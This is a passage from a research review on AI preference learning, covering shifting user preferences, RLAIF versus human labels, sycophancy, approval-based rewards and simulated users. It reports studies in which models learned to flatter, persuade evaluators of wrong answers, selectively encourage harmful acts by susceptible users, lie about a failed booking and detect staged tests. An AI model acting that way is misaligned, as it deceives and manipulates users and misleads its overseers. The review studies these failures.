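An AI with a fixed goal of serving a person's original preferences can even cause the person to lose them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing, although he now rates every step at −10.

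Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find problems with all of them. An AI that considers only the next step can't plan a long campaign to change someone, but it may still serve clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. Their most cautious goal allows the AI to act only in ways that the person would prefer to inaction in every state they could reach, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. These results concern ideal reward maximisers, so they show what behaviour each goal encourages, which a trained model may not learn.

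Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern this influence directly. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue for scoring whole interactions instead of single answers. For example, a programmer may prefer an assistant that just supplies code, but come to rely on it too much. An assistant that admits uncertainty may be less welcome at first but more useful later.

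### A test with two familiar desires and a new one

The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* suggests training a model on desires A, B and C in turn. Trainers can turn this idea into a test by holding C back. Suppose 70% of the simulated users in training want short answers (A) and 30% want long ones (B). The users never state their preference, but they react to each answer with approval or a complaint, and one reaction in ten is misleading. After training, the model's weights stay fixed.

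The testers then introduce five users. One wants A, one wants B, and one wants C, a source for every claim, which no training user wanted. The other two want A for ten reactions, then one switches to B and the other to C. The table compares three models: a fixed model that gives everyone what most training users wanted, a persona table that matches each user to a training user, and an adaptive model.

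| Test user | Fixed model | Persona table | Adaptive model | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short answers (correct) | Short answers (correct) | Short answers (correct) | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| B | Short answers (wrong) | Long answers (correct) | Long answers (correct) | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| C, unseen in training | Short answers (wrong) | Short or long answers, without sources (wrong) | Adds sources after some complaints (correct) | Partly Shenfeld and colleagues; Raventós and colleagues, with number rules |
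| A, then B | Stays short (wrong) | Switches to long answers, slowly | Switches to long answers, quickly | Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy and Qiu and colleagues, but with further training |
| A, then C | Stays short (wrong) | Never adds sources (wrong) | Adds sources after some complaints (correct) | None with frozen weights |

The persona table is slow in the fourth row because it assumes that each user stays the same. Every reaction changes the odds by a factor of nine. If the first ten reactions all point to A, it takes ten contrary reactions to return the odds to where they started and an eleventh to make B more likely. A model that allows for a 5% chance that the user changes their mind at each turn keeps the odds closer to even, so it switches after two contrary reactions. The persona table would switch just as fast if a developer gave it the same allowance, so the rows with C are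 the better test of whether a model can do more than choose between familiar users.

Shenfeld and colleagues nearly fill the first two rows, with their pooled model as the fixed one and their factorised model as one that serves both kinds of user. They only partly fill the third, because every trait of their test users also appeared in training. They could fill it fairly easily by leaving one attribute, such as humour, out of the training data and testing on users who care about it. Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on unseen rules, but learning a rule about numbers may have little in common with learning what a person wants.

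The experiments with change over time come closest to the fourth row, but in both of them the model keeps training after preferences change, so a model with fixed goals would also pass if its developers kept retraining it. None of the experiments above froze a language model's weights and then had a simulated user change their mind during a conversation.

Even a model that passed all five rows might only have learned to give users the format they like. A test of deeper aims would need a different C, such as a user who once wanted answers and now wants to learn to find them without help.

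### How lifelike the change is

The designers of all these tests decide which simulated people to include and how those people change. Researchers often say little about their choice of people. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

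*Persona Generators* (2026) presents programs that create personas across the full range of opinion, including hostile people whom chatbots normally avoid playing. These personas are good for finding users whom a model serves badly, but they don't show how common such users are. The paper recommends using synthetic personas to supplement human participants, not replace them.

If an experimenter lets a current language model decide how a simulated person changes, the changes aren't realistic. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) gave 300 simulated employees fixed personalities and six days of events at work. They then had 36 language models rate each employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense of safety at the end of every day.

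On average, the models correctly reproduced the direction of known relationships 84% of the time, such as more conscientious people being more engaged. But they failed to reproduce how one person's feelings about work vary together from day to day, and larger models weren't consistently more realistic. Although the study didn't measure preferences about AI, a model that can't realistically simulate one person's feelings over a week is unlikely to realistically simulate how their preferences change over a year.

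A capable language model may also detect that the change is staged, for example because a user complains so consistently or changes their mind after exactly ten turns. It might then adapt because it infers that the testers want it to, so a pass is weak evidence that it would adapt to a real change. PEARL's network, with only about 100,000 parameters, is too small for this to be a concern.

A failure can still be informative, because staged changes are usually easier to follow than real ones. If a simulated user complains about short answers several times and the model keeps giving them, it will probably do no better with real users, who often leave without complaining. The failure may not carry over to real users if the model ignored the complaints because the user seemed simulated, or because the new preference made no sense, such as a sudden preference for useless answers. Testers can partly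 check for this by asking the model what the user now wants. If it answers correctly but keeps writing short answers, it has identified the change but is not following it.

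## Human and AI labels compared in training and in deployed systems

Most AI labels used in training replace human labels at lower cost rather than imitate any particular user. Researchers can test how well this works by training the same model once on human labels and once on AI labels, then asking people which model's outputs they prefer.

### The same pairs, labelled twice

Constitutional AI was the first method to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). But it combined AI and human labels, so its success didn't show whether AI labels could replace human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs of responses that people had already compared in existing datasets. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to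 train the smallest PaLM 2 model.

They did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. In the table, the starting model is the small PaLM 2 model before reinforcement learning.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
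| Helpful conversation: wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

When people compared the two trained models, the one trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful conversation. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. The length adjustment matters because both kinds of training made the summaries about a fifth longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. The cost estimate uses 2023 prices, and by Lambert's figures the cost gap has since widened to at least a hundredfold.

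The AI labels worked this well even though they often differed from the human ones. With the best prompts, the labeller agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless pairs. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% agreement between human annotators, but the comparison favours the AI labeller because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been confident. Reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting held-out human choices than those trained on human labels, by 8 percentage points for helpful conversation. Many of these disagreements were probably over responses of similar quality, where the wrong choice matters little.

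The labeller doesn't need to be more capable than the model being trained. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled summaries, the trained model still beat the starting model 68% of the time. In a separate test on helpful conversation, the starting model scored its own answers during training, and people preferred the result 66% of the time. This is possible because judging an answer is easier than writing a good one.

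AlpacaFarm's results were less favourable to AI labels, since human judges rated its model trained on human labels above those trained on simulated ones.

### Newer tests and what developers disclose

A more recent test gives less support for replacing human labels outright. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair from four preference datasets, and flipped the label whenever the rejected response scored higher. The new labels therefore agreed with GPT-4o on every pair except ties. Llama 3 models trained on them with DPO earned lower average rewards on all four datasets than models trained on the original labels. The average fell from 6.00 to 5.77 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and from 6.51 to 5.30 on HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset.

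Yeh and Li raised the average reward on three of the four datasets by deleting the pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, and on all four by deleting those on which most of a group of six reward models disagreed. However, a reward model also did the scoring, and it may share preferences with those six. If a pair is disputed because the annotator has unusual tastes, deleting it also removes the kind of variation that personalised training needs, and the average reward doesn't measure that loss.

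The training algorithm can also affect which labels appear better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labeled comparisons with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. When the models were trained with IPO, a variant of DPO, a small group of human judges preferred the one trained on the probe's labels to the one trained on the original labels. With DPO itself, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, they preferred the model trained on the original labels.

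Developers' choices between human and AI labels could be useful evidence, but developers disclose little about them. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Meta described how it used human comparisons to train Llama 2, including four degrees of preference, but gave no comparable information in follow-up work. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams skip human data and use AI labels or existing reward models. Others combine human and AI labels, as in the open reward model *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for which human-verified labels guided the AI labelling. These choices may reflect cost more than quality.

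### Random errors and consistent errors

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". AI labels tend to be low-noise and high-bias, and a model can learn very different things from two sources with the same error rate.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of answers, and most people prefer one answer in each pair. In 8,000 pairs the answers are about equally long, and in the other 2,000 the preferred answer is much shorter. Human annotators mislabel a random 20% of the pairs. An AI labeller judges the first 8,000 perfectly but always picks the longer answer in the other 2,000. The annotators and the AI each get 2,000 labels wrong.

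| Kind of pair | Human labels, right–wrong | AI labels, right–wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 6,400–1,600 | 8,000–0 |
| Better answer much shorter | 1,600–400 | 0–2,000 |

In the second row, the human labels still favour the better answer by four to one. The number of wrong labels, 400, would typically vary by about 18 by chance, so they almost certainly won't become the majority. A reward model fitted to these labels ranks the answers correctly, scoring the shorter one about 1.39 (ln 4) higher. A model fitted to the AI labels learns the wrong order, and collecting ten times as many doesn't help, because the split only goes from 0–2,000 to 0–20,000.

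Over-optimisation can then spread the error. For example, if a fifth of the training pairs are biased towards longer answers, the model can learn to pad nearly every answer.

Random errors cancel out only if the data has many pairs of the same kind. With three such pairs instead of 2,000, the human labels would favour the wrong answer about 10% of the time. Human errors aren't purely random either. If most annotators prefer answers with the same flaw, adding annotators reinforces that preference, just as adding AI labels does.

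### Biases of AI labellers

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure and correct. Lee, Phatale and colleagues showed their AI labellers each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, almost always the first, while the smallest did so in 56% of cases, almost always the second. Averaging the two judgments cancels most of this bias because swapping the order reverses it. Biases about length and style are harder to correct because those features belong to the answers themselves and stay the same in either order.

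An AI labeller may also favour text written by a language model. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The AI rater gave the AI-written feedback higher scores than human raters did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower scores. If a labeller with this bias supplies the training data, the trained model may learn to write more like the labeller, whether or not people want it to.

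Asking an AI labeller again does little to correct such errors. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) reports that repeated AI ratings agreed with each other with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 1.00, while two trained human raters reached 0.72 to 0.79 on qualities such as encouragement and urgency. The AI labeller was much more consistent than a person, but it agreed with the human raters only about as well as they agreed with each other. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues averaged 16 AI judgements, each based on a separately sampled chain of reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

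The instructions given to an AI judge can also introduce bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines this for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. A language model wrote scoring instructions for each value and for its opposite. The prompt for writing them didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony called for rewarding answers that avoid correcting users' factual errors.

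Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model under each set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise its opposite. This small gap appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. Among 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was reversed for some, so AI labels don't always encourage sycophancy.

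### What human labellers reward

Human labellers can be careless. Lambert describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences their choice too much, as one would expect if they were skimming. Companies can monitor the annotators they hire but have less control over ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two different models, estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and training only on the attentive users' labels.

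People may also reward answers that sound right. A user study by Wen and colleagues, cited in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found that RLHF can teach a model to convince human evaluators that its wrong answers are correct. Adding annotators won't correct this if the same confident explanation persuades all of them.

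The evidence that people reward agreement is weaker than the usual account of sycophancy suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader rate how much the responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote for one of two models' responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Some of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right.

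The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. Lambert says it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, since a different person may be less inclined to reward agreement.

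Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.5 higher. If the answers differ in nothing else, the best policy under the usual training objective agrees

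0.3 × exp(0.5/β) / (0.3 × exp(0.5/β) + 0.7)

of the time, where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That is 41% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 0.25. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer if the prompt included someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user merely objected to an answer they had already given, they usually kept it. Every version with further training changed its answer more often after such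 objections, including those trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

### Approval from real users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect human feedback without the cost of hiring annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using a new reward based on these buttons. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

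OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of the changes, so the case doesn't show how much user feedback contributed.

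The GPT-4o update shows that asking more users may not reveal sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, said in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is "risky".

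OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with simulated users and found that placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Giving a model more information about a user can therefore make it more agreeable without any new preference training.

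Meta ran a more controlled test of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, often at the end of a conversation. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

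| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The reward model predicted real behaviour well, with its average score correlating at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But as the weight on hearts increased, helpfulness scores fell, and both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the baseline. The chatbot's tone became more "bubbly", and with too much optimisation it repeatedly ended its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Predicting user approval accurately is therefore not enough if the developer wants to increase something else.

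### Learning whom to manipulate

In both cases, the companies noticed a change in the model's general manner. A model could instead behave badly only towards users who reward it, which would be much harder to notice. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users because deliberately exposing real people to such a model would raise ethical problems.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B to earn approval from users simulated by language models in several kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users approved if the chatbot encouraged them, while the others approved of sound advice. The two groups had different background descriptions, which the chatbot could read. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately.

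The chatbot had learned to recognise different users and give each one answers they would approve of, which the any-desire scheme described earlier would reward. Ordinary annotation carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't target individuals. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

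Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same on them as the original. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In another scenario, a chatbot whose ticket-booking tool failed learned to lie that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

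The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify users who reward harmful advice, even if they are rare. It doesn't show how many real users would reward such advice, because the researchers chose what each simulated user would approve of. In the maze experiments described earlier, models given ordinary training often failed to learn exceptions that made up a few percent of the levels. In this experiment, the background descriptions may have made the exceptions easy to learn.

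### Shared judgements and personal ones

AI labels often work well when most people would agree on the better answer, for example that a summary should be accurate or that a model should refuse to help with violence. Comparisons of human and AI labels are much weaker evidence about contested or personal judgements, partly because a 50% win rate or a pooled reward score can hide an even split between people who firmly disagree.

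This probably isn't what happened in Google's test, where the evaluators mostly ranked the answers alike, with a concordance of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But this also means the test covered tasks on which people largely agree. Pyatkin argues in *The Limits of Preferences* that on other tasks, annotators often disagree because they have different viewpoints, not because some are mistaken. A general AI labeller that always gives the same verdict on a given pair can't represent this kind of disagreement.

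Predicting individual choices is harder. In an experiment described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model simulated individual buyers' responses to product descriptions and was right 61.6% of the time. According to the paper, this is useful for preliminary checks but too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

An AI judge can prefer an answer that serves the user less well. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares two revisions of a chatbot's answer, one written with the user's feedback and one without. The revisions written without feedback fixed the user's problem less often, but the AI judge preferred them in most settings.

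## Models trained on simulated people and tried on real ones

Few developers can collect enough labels from each person to train a model on, so several research groups have trained models on simulated people. They then tested the models on real people, since only real people can say whether a model's answers suit them. Researchers call the drop in performance from simulated to real people the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics.

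Robotics also supplied a popular remedy, domain randomisation. A robot trained in one simulation may rely on details that the simulation gets wrong, such as how slippery the floor is. Engineers instead train it in many simulations, randomly varying the friction and the look of the scene. If the range is wide enough, the real world falls inside it, so no single simulation has to be accurate. The argument for simulated desires is similar, in that the desires need to vary widely but don't have to be ones that anyone holds.

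Variation among people is harder to simulate than variation among floors. Friction is a number, so an engineer can choose a range that almost certainly contains the real value. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people's wants differ, so a developer could create thousands of simulated users and still leave out something real users care about.

### Learning a person's taste from a few choices

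*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), short for few-shot preference optimisation, applied domain randomisation to preferences by treating each simulated user as a separate environment with its own reward function. At each training step, the program picks a simulated user and puts up to eight of that user's labelled comparisons into the language model's input. It then adds a new question with two answers and adjusts the model to favour the one this user preferred. The next step uses another user, who may prefer the opposite answer to the same question, so the model has to use the examples to do well for both users.

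This is a form of meta-learning, in which each user is a small learning task and the model practises learning new ones. After training, the model's weights stay fixed, so it adapts to a new person only through the choices in its input. With eight choices between two answers, it can distinguish at most 2^8 = 256 kinds of user.

Singh and colleagues generated over a million synthetic preferences for three tasks. In the first, users wanted positive or negative reviews, either brief or long, of films, programmes and books. In the second, up to 550 users wanted explanations suited to their education. The third, which is the one they later tried on real people, had 1,500 personas and everyday questions, such as what to do in San Francisco at the weekend.

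The examples in the input are useful only if choices differ between users and are consistent within each user. If all the simulated users chose alike, the model could ignore the examples and give everyone the popular answer. The model would also learn to ignore them if each user chose erratically, because they wouldn't predict that user's next choice.

To make the choices differ, Singh and colleagues had a language model list several viewpoints on each question and then write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. They measured how similar ten answers to the same question were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from a small Llama model scored 0.94 at a high temperature and 0.78 with viewpoints. Answers from a mix of models with viewpoints scored 0.71.

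Consistency was harder, because a short persona description leaves most tastes open. If a description doesn't mention food, the labeller might choose vegan cake for that persona in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o go through a set of comparisons for each persona and label each pair according to the description. If the description didn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description so that later labels would agree with that choice.

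They measured the effect as entropy, which is 0 nats if a persona always gives the same label to a pair and 0.69 if it chooses each label half the time. Refining the descriptions cut the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that is equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. A labeller with a 97–3 split would agree with itself about 94% of the time, while the ten people who judged the same chatbot answers twice agreed with themselves 68% of the time. The refined personas are therefore probably much more consistent than real users.

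The random choices also keep the personas from being pure stereotypes. One persona, a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst, appreciates "character customization", apparently in video games. But tastes assigned one at a time may not fit together as a real person's do. Singh and colleagues call both diversity and consistency crucial, but they don't report training a model on data that lacked one or the other, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

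GPT-4o judged the results for synthetic users who were not in the training data, using each user's persona description. The win rates are against the starting model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Wins on synthetic users |
|---|---|
| Starting model, shown the user's choices without further training | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
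| Starting model, given the user's true description | 90.9% |

In the fourth row, the model writes a description of the user based on their choices, then uses it when answering. The descriptions can be useful without being very accurate. For one persona, a 53-year-old travel blogger, the model correctly inferred that she liked new experiences and responsible choices. But it missed the travel writing, described her as a nature lover, and suggested that she volunteer in a community garden.

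### The trial with fifty people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model used those choices to personalise its answers to 11 more. Participants preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the starting model's and 72.3% of the time over those of a supervised model trained to imitate the varied answers in the synthetic data. The researchers kept the competing answers similar in length and format, with the same number of viewpoints, so these features probably don't explain participants' preferences.

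The trial didn't include a model trained on pooled preferences, the most important comparison for judging personalisation. On synthetic users, pooled training raised the win rate to 72.4% without any information about the user. Some or even all of FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people could therefore come from answers that nearly everyone prefers.

FSPO's win rate against the starting model was about 14 points lower with people than with synthetic users, but this may not be a fault of the simulation. Suppose people's choices match their stable preferences 80% of the time, the rough figure from the repeated judgements described earlier. A true win rate of 82.6% would then appear as

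0.8 × 82.6% + 0.2 × 17.4% ≈ 69.6%

which is close to the result. On the same assumption, the pooled model's 72.4% would appear as about 63.4%. The trial would have had to detect a gap of some six points between the two, and with at most 550 judgements for each comparison it could only just have done so. Asking people to choose directly between FSPO's answers and the pooled model's would be a better test.

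Singh and colleagues also ran FSPO on PRISM's human ratings, where it predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. This supports the training method but not the use of synthetic data. Predicting ratings is easier than writing answers that suit someone, and PRISM-X found little gain from personalised training when people judged the answers. The trial with 50 people deliberately used harmless questions, mostly about recommendations. Its results may not apply to questions about values, where a persona's invented opinions could differ more from real people's.

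### Simulated users who talk back

In FSPO, the simulated user only picks an answer. An assistant that has to find out what someone wants over several messages needs a simulated user who can also reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used GPT-4o-mini to play such users. Their method scores each possible response by what happens next. It simulates up to two more exchanges, repeats this three times, and averages

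task success − length penalty + engagement score

over the resulting conversations. The task might be to produce a document close to one that only the simulated user has seen. A question about the tone of an article earns nothing for task success when the assistant asks it, but it can lead to a better article two messages later.

In the trial, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

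This is good evidence that the method as a whole helps real users. It doesn't show that the simulated users were realistic, because the trial included no assistant trained with a different simulator. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make vague requests at the start of a conversation, and any simulated user who withholds information might teach an assistant to ask for it.

### Changing only the simulator

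Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, made the missing comparison. They started with identical copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained each against a different user simulator, keeping the training algorithm and the AI judges the same. The judges knew what the simulated user wanted, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation. The four simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

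- Plain role-play followed a prompt from *CollabLLM*.
- Role-play with real openings began with a real user's first message from WildChat, and the model wrote the rest.
- Role-play with personas also began with real messages, and some of its users were impatient, wandered off topic or made many typing errors.
- The fine-tuned simulator, built on the recipe of Naous and colleagues, had learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It too began with real messages.

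In the trial, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants, picked one, and continued from it. The assistant trained on plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained on plain role-play.

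Fine-tuning may not account for all of this advantage. The two simulators in the trial differed in their opening messages as well as their later ones, because plain role-play invented its openings. Suh and colleagues didn't try assistants trained with the other two role-play versions on people, but they tested them on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging each reply. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. Training raised this to 53.6% with plain role-play, 56.6% with real openings, 57.7% with real openings and personas, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator.

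Real opening messages therefore helped more than the personas, which added a small gain that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against relying on invented personas for variety, but it isn't strong, because these personas covered only a few styles of behaviour. FSPO's personas varied much more widely, but in their tastes, not in how they talked.

A larger model didn't make role-play significantly more useful. When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, the trained assistant's score rose from 57.7% to 59.2%. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the score from 61.5% to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a stronger chatbot writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones, whereas a larger model trained on real messages can imitate them more closely.

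The trial may show a larger benefit from fine-tuning the simulator than other tasks would, because it tested writing, where the choice of simulator matters most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was 12.9 points for creative writing but not significant for mathematics or coding, where a good reply depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

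### What a test on simulated users can miss

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant on every simulator, including one fine-tuned on later conversations they had kept out of training. The table shows the AI judges' average scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on plain role-play | Trained on role-play with real openings | Trained on role-play with personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
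|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested on plain role-play, the assistant trained on it gained 20 points and finished almost level with the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. Against the fine-tuned simulators, it fell about 10 points behind. Testing only on plain role-play would therefore make the simulators look equally good. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to role-play's cooperative, predictable users, who lead the assistant through a small range of conversations and give it little practice with anything else.

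Testing on several simulators therefore seems a good way to rank assistants before a trial with people, but it is unreliable for predicting how much people will notice. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, training on plain role-play raised the assistant's score from the AI judges by 12 points, yet the participants couldn't tell that assistant from the untrained one. The participants only did writing tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

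A developer who has real conversations may not need a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant by giving it the first part of a real conversation and scoring only its next reply. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, satisfying 61.0% of checklist items against 61.5%. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. In simulated conversations of several turns, the simulator-trained assistant scored about 1 to 2 points higher. No human participant compared the two assistants, so the benefit of simulating later turns is uncertain.

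### Choosing an answer and writing a message

The results of FSPO and the study by Suh and colleagues seem to conflict on role-play. The FSPO model was trained on labels that a language model gave while playing invented people, and it did well with real people. Suh and colleagues also trained on a language model's plain role-play, but this gave no improvement that people could detect.

One likely reason is that a simulated judge only has to pick one of two answers, while a simulated user has to write a message, and the assistant learns from everything in it, including its length, tone and spelling. If simulated users explain themselves clearly and real users don't, the assistant will have had little practice with unclear messages. The errors also build up, because each message affects the rest of the conversation.

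FSPO also has the advantage of getting nine real choices from each new person. Training on synthetic users therefore only has to teach the model how to infer tastes from choices, not what any real person would choose. An assistant trained on role-played conversations has no such data to correct it, so any wrong expectations it learned about how users talk carry over into its first real conversation.

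The evidence for FSPO is also weaker, because Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator, while FSPO's trial left out the pooled model. A similar trial for FSPO would test two copies on new participants, one trained on personas and the other on real people's choices.

Fine-tuning the simulator made its messages more realistic, but AI judges still scored the conversations, so the simulator wasn't a source of human preferences either. If the judges' scores didn't reflect what people want, more realistic messages wouldn't fix that.

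### Practice partners in games

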